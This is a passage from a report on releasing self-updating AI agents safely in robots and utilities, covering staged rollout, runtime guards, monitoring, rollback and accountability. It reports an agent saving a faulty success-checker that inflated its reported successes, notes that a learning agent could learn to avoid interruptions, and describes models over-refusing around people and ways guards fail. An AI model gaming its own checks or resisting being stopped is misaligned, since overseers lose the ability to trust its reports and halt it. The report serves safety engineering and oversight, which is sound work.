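CIP-010-4 doesn't mention model weights or an agent's memory. If the voltage agent saved a note that a substation tolerates low voltage, its decisions could change while every program in the baseline stayed the same. The company can include weights, instructions and memory in the baseline by treating them as custom software. The baseline describes what is installed on the company's own computers, so it may not show that a supplier has changed a model running in a distant data centre. As with medical devices, the contract should guarantee a fixed version or notice of changes.

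The standard also does not settle whether a company may authorise a whole class of future updates at once, as the FDA can with a change plan. Its examples of evidence refer to a person or group approving a change. A company that wants automatic updates should get its regulator's view first.

The largest gap in the requirements is outside the high-voltage grid. NERC's standards generally don't cover the local networks that deliver power to homes, and state rules for those networks vary. Federal law requires US water systems serving more than 3,300 people to review their risks, including those to their electronic systems, every five years. An agent that updated itself every week would go through about 260 versions between reviews.

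## Releasing an update in stages, with limits outside the agent

Once an update has passed the acceptance rule and met the law of its sector, the operator still has to decide when the new version may act and how much damage it could do if the tests missed something. These decisions depend largely on whether the agent stays frozen in use, changes offline between releases, or learns as it operates.

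### Frozen, offline or live

A frozen agent keeps the same weights, code, memory and tools throughout its service. Each day's work therefore adds evidence about the same system, so the warehouse arm could build up a long record of harmless operation, which weekly updates would keep resetting. The drawback is that a frozen agent can't adapt as conditions change. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a robot's tasks, surroundings and body drift over years of use, while most robots discard the experience that could help them adapt. A frozen version therefore needs an expiry date or a list of changes that trigger a retest. Freezing is the best choice for safety controllers, which should behave the same way every day.

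With offline updates, the agent modifies a copy of itself and the operator releases each version separately. People can inspect and test a version before it controls the arm. The drawback is delay, because an arm that drops a new kind of box will keep dropping it until the next release. In the meantime, the operator can limit the damage by setting the arm to reject that box, which requires no learning.

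Live learning makes most sense when waiting is more dangerous than adapting. A pilot whose aircraft has a jammed control surface can't wait for engineers to retrain the controller. But a live update takes effect before anyone can test it, so a wrong lesson can affect the next movement. The risk depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to change, since engineers can test a range of grip forces in advance but not every program an agent might write.

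For most robots, hospitals and utilities, offline updating is the sensible default. An operator can also let the agent adjust a few numbers while it runs, within tested limits, and keep the safety functions frozen.

### What aircraft show about live adjustment

Aviation has decades of experience with controllers that adjust themselves in use. On 15 November 1967, the experimental rocket plane X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Its MH-96 controller continually adjusted its own gains, which set how strongly the control surfaces respond. As of 2014, the crash was the only fatal accident of a crewed aircraft or spacecraft with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014).

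Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the trouble to an experiment on the wing, whose motor began to spark a minute after launch and disturbed the electrical system. Adams reported warning lights, but ground control let the flight continue. Almost three minutes after the disturbance began, the plane went into a spin. It came out of the spin in an upside-down dive, and seven seconds later the MH-96 controller entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation in which it swung the control surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The plane began to break up 17 seconds later.

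Loads from the MH-96's oscillation destroyed the plane, though the MH-96 didn't start the emergency. Engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near its highest gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, as the procedure required. This protection depended on the pilot's memory, and Adams apparently forgot the step under an extremely high workload.

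Later tests made disengagement automatic. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in 2006. A neural network adjusted the controls in flight after the team simulated a failure, such as a jammed tail surface. A separate limiter allowed small, fast commands within a window, which could drift slowly to allow large, gradual corrections. If a command kept pushing against the edge of the window, the limiter eventually switched the experimental system off. Crossing a fixed outer boundary switched it off immediately.

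The team also kept to manoeuvres whose worst predicted load was at most 70% of the structure's design limit. It had hoped to run its load model on board as another safeguard, but the flight computer didn't have enough memory. Bomben and colleagues later judged that the model wouldn't have been accurate enough anyway, since they had to keep correcting it after flights.

In later tests on an F-18, NASA used simpler adaptive controllers, partly because they are easier to verify. For the flights reported in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues chose a speed and altitude at which no combination of control-surface positions could overload the aircraft, and the pilot would have enough height to recover after losing control. Under these conditions, even a badly wrong command would have been survivable.

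The same F-18 tested an adaptive controller for a NASA rocket in 2013. One design goal was to "do no harm" by returning to the ordinary controller's settings when no adaptation was needed. The controller met its objectives, but *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) reports an unexpected problem in some simulated failures. When the pilot moved the stick forcefully to get a stronger response, the controller treated the movements as unwanted vibration and lowered the gain, which worked against the pilot. Tests of a live-learning agent should therefore include the people who will work with it.

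All these controllers adjusted gains or limited corrections within a fixed design. They are a precedent for live adjustment within firm limits, but not for an agent that rewrites its own control program while in use.

### From simulation to wider service

Staged release gives a new version more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. The table shows a possible plan for the warehouse arm, with invented thresholds.

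| Stage | What the new version controls | Evidence for moving up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A simulated arm, with delays, sensor faults and people nearby | It passes the acceptance rule and meets its deadlines | A simulated injury |
| Running alongside | Nothing, while the old version does the work | Staff find no unsafe choice in a week of proposals | An unsafe or late proposal |
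| Guarded trials | One arm in a fenced area, at low speed and with light boxes | 300 harmless picks, with every guard intervention explained | Contact with a person or fixed object |
| Limited service | One arm doing ordinary work | 14,000 harmless picks, with no more drops or interventions than before | A near miss that the tests did not predict |
| Wider service | More arms, a few at a time | The same results on each new group | A serious failure on any arm |

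The candidate that broke four simulated tasks near people would go back to the first row, even though it has made 300 harmless picks.

Simulation comes first because failures there hurt nobody, but training in a simulator can make a robot perform worse in the real world. In PlayWorld, a system described by Luo and colleagues, prolonged training in a learned simulator kept raising the simulated reward while success on the real robot fell, because the robot had adapted to small errors in the simulator.

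When the new version runs alongside the old one, it receives the same live sensor data, but its commands go only to a log. If the two versions choose the same grasp for 13,300 of the week's 14,000 boxes, staff can concentrate on the other 700. They may spot an obviously dangerous choice, but they can't tell whether the new grasps would have held, because the arm never tried them. The test also can't show how the new version would recover from its own mistakes, because the old version determines every situation the new one encounters. The new version has to run on separate hardware, or it may slow down the old one.

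Guarded trials supply the missing physical evidence, and limited service catches faults too rare to show up in the trials. Suppose a new version drops one box in 200. It has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trial picks without a drop. In limited service, one arm would then drop about 10 boxes a day, and the fault would soon be obvious. If the operator installed the update on 100 arms at once, they would drop about 1,000 boxes on the first day.

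These stages take more than two weeks, while the agent proposes an update every week. The operator can keep accepting updates in the simulator and release only every fourth or fifth version, so that each released version has time to build a record.

### How runtime guards work

Some guards check an action only before it starts. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares such guards with a system that also monitors the robot as it moves. In 1,000 simulated trials per method, the full system and two designs that only checked beforehand each blocked 96% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed after the start, for example when a person came close, the designs without monitoring always carried on, while the full system did so in 22% of cases. Monitoring is clearly necessary, but a system that continues unsafely that often doesn't protect people well enough.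 Qin and colleagues have not yet tested their system on a physical robot.

#### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex design combines a capable but unverified controller, a simpler verified one and a switch between them. In each control cycle, the switch checks whether the verified controller could still keep the system safe after the unverified controller's next command. If not, the verified controller takes over, because waiting for an actual violation would be too late.

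Suppose the warehouse arm moves towards a rack at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs 0.15 m to brake. The switch has to act at least 0.25 m from the rack. If an update lets the arm carry heavier boxes and doubles its braking distance to 0.30 m, the switch has to act at least 0.40 m from the rack. Left unchanged, it would act 0.15 m too late.

The neural version, called the Neural Simplex Architecture, also retrains the unverified controller during operation and later returns control to it. The controller that resumes work is no longer the one that people tested, so safety depends on the switch and the verified controller, both of which have to stay outside the agent's reach. According to Luo and colleagues, the architecture's developers tried it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

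#### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a system approach a danger only as fast as its remaining safety margin allows. Let $x$ be the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and $u$ the command. Suppose the system moves according to $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. Engineers define a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The guard permits a command only if

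$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \bigl(f(x) + g(x)u\bigr) \geq -\alpha\,h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which the margin $h$ changes. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. For $h$ to be a control barrier function, at least one available command must satisfy the inequality everywhere in the safe region. If the agent's command fails the test, the guard usually substitutes the closest command that passes.

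For an arm that moves straight towards a fixed limit, $h$ can be the remaining distance. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the guard allows at most 1 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.1 m, so in theory the arm never crosses the limit.

Delayed distance readings can defeat this guarantee. If the readings are half a second old and the arm starts 0.5 m from the limit, the guard allows a speed of 1 m/s. Its reading is still 0.5 m when the arm gets to the limit, so the arm arrives without slowing down. A camera that overstates the distance by 5 cm can also let the arm go 5 cm too far. Zhou and colleagues point to a version of the guard that allows for known sensing errors and that researchers tested on a Segway with a camera.

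Other researchers let the safe region change as the robot gathers data. Nguyen and colleagues consider this important for robots whose bodies and surroundings change. But the guard then becomes a second learning system, which engineers have to test as carefully as the agent.

#### Rule-based shields

A shield enforces rules such as "never open the gripper above a walkway". Engineers write the rules in a formal language and build a model of what each action could lead to. The shield allows an action only if the robot could still obey every rule afterwards, however the surroundings in the model change. It can prevent harmful sequences of individually harmless actions, such as closing the only exit and then moving towards a person.

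#### What each guard assumes

| Guard | Sensing | Timing | Dynamics | An update that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller | The switch knows the true position, speed and load | The fallback takes over before recovery becomes impossible | Braking works as it did in tests | The arm learns to carry heavier boxes |
| Control barrier function | Errors stay within known limits | Readings are recent and commands take effect promptly | The equations predict how the arm moves | New image processing delays the readings |
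| Rule-based shield | The sensors detect every event that the rules mention | The check finishes before the action starts | The model includes everything that can happen next | The agent builds a tool with an action that the model lacks |

An update can change what a command means. Robot models often output scaled numbers, which other software converts into physical units. Luo and colleagues note that retraining can change the scale, so a limit set in the old numbers would correspond to a different physical value. A guard should therefore check the final speed or force sent to the motors. The guard also needs its own computer and access rights.

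### LEASH: a guard that looks at meaning

LEASH, a safety guard that researchers published in November 2026, tries to catch errors that a check on distances and speeds alone would miss, such as a robot gently lowering a phone into a bowl of water. It does this by judging what an action means in the current camera image. One gate checks the user's instruction, a second checks each proposed action, and a third pauses the robot before it opens its gripper or pours. A small, fast model gives each request a safety score. The gates and the model that plans the robot's actions all receive the same 13 safety rules.

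Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on the hazardous tasks in their RoboRisk benchmark, with 276 simulated runs per condition. A run counted as a safe success if the robot completed the task safely or rightly refused or stopped.

| Simulated arm | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without LEASH | Safe success with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
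| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

On the physical arm, four of the five models caused no harm in 13 runs each with LEASH, and each had 11 safe successes. Without LEASH, each of the four caused harm in 2 to 5 runs. The fifth model, Grok 4.7, caused harm in 5 of its 13 runs with LEASH, down from 10 without it.

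For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, LEASH lengthened the average simulated run by only 1.7%, from 245.2 to 249.3 seconds. But each check takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds, which is far too slow to stop an arm when someone reaches in, so an operator would still need an ordinary safety controller.

The planning models without LEASH didn't receive the safety rules, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the gates. Judging from the logs, much of the protection seems to have come from the models. In simulation, the first gate blocked only about half of the unsafe instructions, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. With the weaker GPT-6 Luna, the same type of gates let 25 to 33 unsafe actions through. An update that makes the planning model less likely to refuse unsafe instructions could therefore weaken LEASH even if the gates don't change.

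The rules also closely match the benchmark's hazards, from allergies to liquids near electronics, so the results may be worse for hazards the rules don't cover. In simulated tasks that required remembering earlier information, LEASH lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe success from 67% to 49%.

Even with LEASH, the models did worse around people on the physical arm than in simulation. GPT-6 Astra safely moved a dangerous object past a simulated hand in 16 of 18 runs without LEASH, but on the physical arm, the four best models still failed both tasks that required working around a hand. The physical tests used a mannequin as the person. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models that had refused started work at once, although the cameras and calibration were the same. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in rules make the models overly cautious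 around people.

### Monitoring a version in service

A guard can hide an agent's deterioration because the robot keeps succeeding while the guard corrects more of the agent's commands. Suppose the guard on the warehouse arm intervened in 4 of 2,000 picks a day with the old version and intervenes in 20 with the new one. The arm still completes as many picks as before, but if the guard misses one unsafe command in 1,000, the expected time between accidents falls from 250 days to 50.

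Zhou and colleagues recommend logging both the command the agent proposed and the one the robot carried out. They also warn against raising alarm thresholds just to get fewer interventions. The operator should set a limit in advance, for instance that a version returns to guarded trials if its intervention rate doubles.

Near misses, such as the arm stopping within 10 cm of a hand, happen more often than injuries, so tracking them can reveal a problem weeks earlier. But an update can change how near misses relate to injuries. A version that moves faster might have fewer near misses but cause worse injuries when it hits someone, so the log should include speed and force as well as distance.

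Interventions may also increase because of new packaging or a worn gripper. The operator can keep the old version on one arm for comparison. If both versions get worse, the surroundings or the hardware probably changed. If only the new one does, the update is the likelier cause.

The monitoring can't depend on the agent's own account of its success. Luo and colleagues report a simulated run of a system called SEAR in which an agent saved a faulty program for checking whether it had succeeded. The program counted 699 later attempts as successes, but 91% of them had failed. That run ended with a real success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two similar runs without the program.

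Rescues can mislead an agent in the same way. If a worker catches a slipping box and the log records a successful pick, the next update may reinforce the bad grasp. The log has to show who or what was in control at each moment, so that the agent doesn't get credit for someone else's correction.

### What rollback can and can't restore

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version, and the parts of that version have to work together. An old grasping model may not be able to use notes that a newer version has reorganised, or may send commands that the new control software scales differently. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend restoring a whole set of versions tested together. For the warehouse arm, the set would include the weights, code, memory, tools, calibration and guard settings. The operator should practise the switch before an emergency, including what the arm does with a box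 it's holding.

Rolling back the agent's memory completely would erase any safety facts that the discarded version recorded, such as a damaged rack or a patient's allergy. These facts belong in a separate record that people maintain. The operator should also set aside the experience that the faulty version collected, or the agent may learn the same mistake again from its own logs.

Rollback restores only software, so any injury or damage remains. In a hospital, patients have already received the treatment that the faulty version recommended. On a power grid, the old version takes over with the switches wherever the new one left them. Before rolling back, the operator therefore has to bring the system into a safe physical state and check that the old version's tests still apply. Limits on speed, force or dose have to be in place before the update acts, because rollback cannot undo the damage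 they are meant to prevent.

### Where a human decision helps

A person is most useful when there is time to think and the automatic checks are unreliable. Luo and colleagues list four such moments: before contact that can't be undone, in a situation the agent hasn't practised, when signals about the outcome conflict, and when someone proposes to change a safety component. Moving a version from one stage to the next is another such moment, because the reviewer can take a day to decide.

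People are unreliable as an emergency stop. A supervisor who takes a second to react can't stop a robot arm that is half a metre from someone and moving towards them at 1 m/s. Adams had 17 seconds to respond to the X-15's oscillation, but he was diving upside down at the time. Ground control had a much better opportunity to intervene minutes earlier, when the warning lights came on. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted it then. The staff who watch an agent need rules that require them to stop it at the first unexplained warning, even if the task seems to be going well.

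Some limits should hold even when a person approves the action. When a robot in the RoboRisk tests asked for permission, the researchers always told it to go ahead, but under LEASH the gates could still reject the action. Such limits should also hold when a manager approves an action in a hurry to clear a backlog.

An agent that keeps learning and earns a reward for each finished task may also learn to avoid interruptions if it is stopped often. Luo and colleagues note that some learning methods, such as Q-learning, treat interruptions neutrally, but an agent that rewrites its own learning method could lose this property. The stop button should work through hardware that the agent can't influence.

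### Who answers for a version the agent wrote

An agent can't pay compensation, lose a licence or explain itself to an injured worker, so responsibility has to rest with people and companies. EU machinery law already places duties on whoever modifies a machine, and the US Food and Drug Administration holds a device's maker responsible even when another company changes the underlying model.

People decide whether an agent can change itself, which parts it can change, and what tests and limits apply. They can fairly answer for those choices even when no person wrote or fully understands the resulting code. Holding a supervisor responsible is harder to justify when that person has to approve dozens of updates a day and has no real power to refuse. It would only protect the people who designed the arrangement.

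The operator should name one person to authorise each release and give that person enough time and evidence to refuse it. Luo and colleagues recommend recording, for every change, the model and instructions that produced it, the altered code, the data, the test results and the decision. Investigators can then find out whether the agent's maker supplied a faulty test, the operator skipped a stage or someone disabled a guard.

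The X-15 inquiry shows why investigators need to look beyond the last person at the controls. The pilot, Adams, forgot a switch, but Barshi and colleagues traced the underlying cause to managers, who had not required environmental tests of the wing experiment because they didn't consider it critical to the flight.
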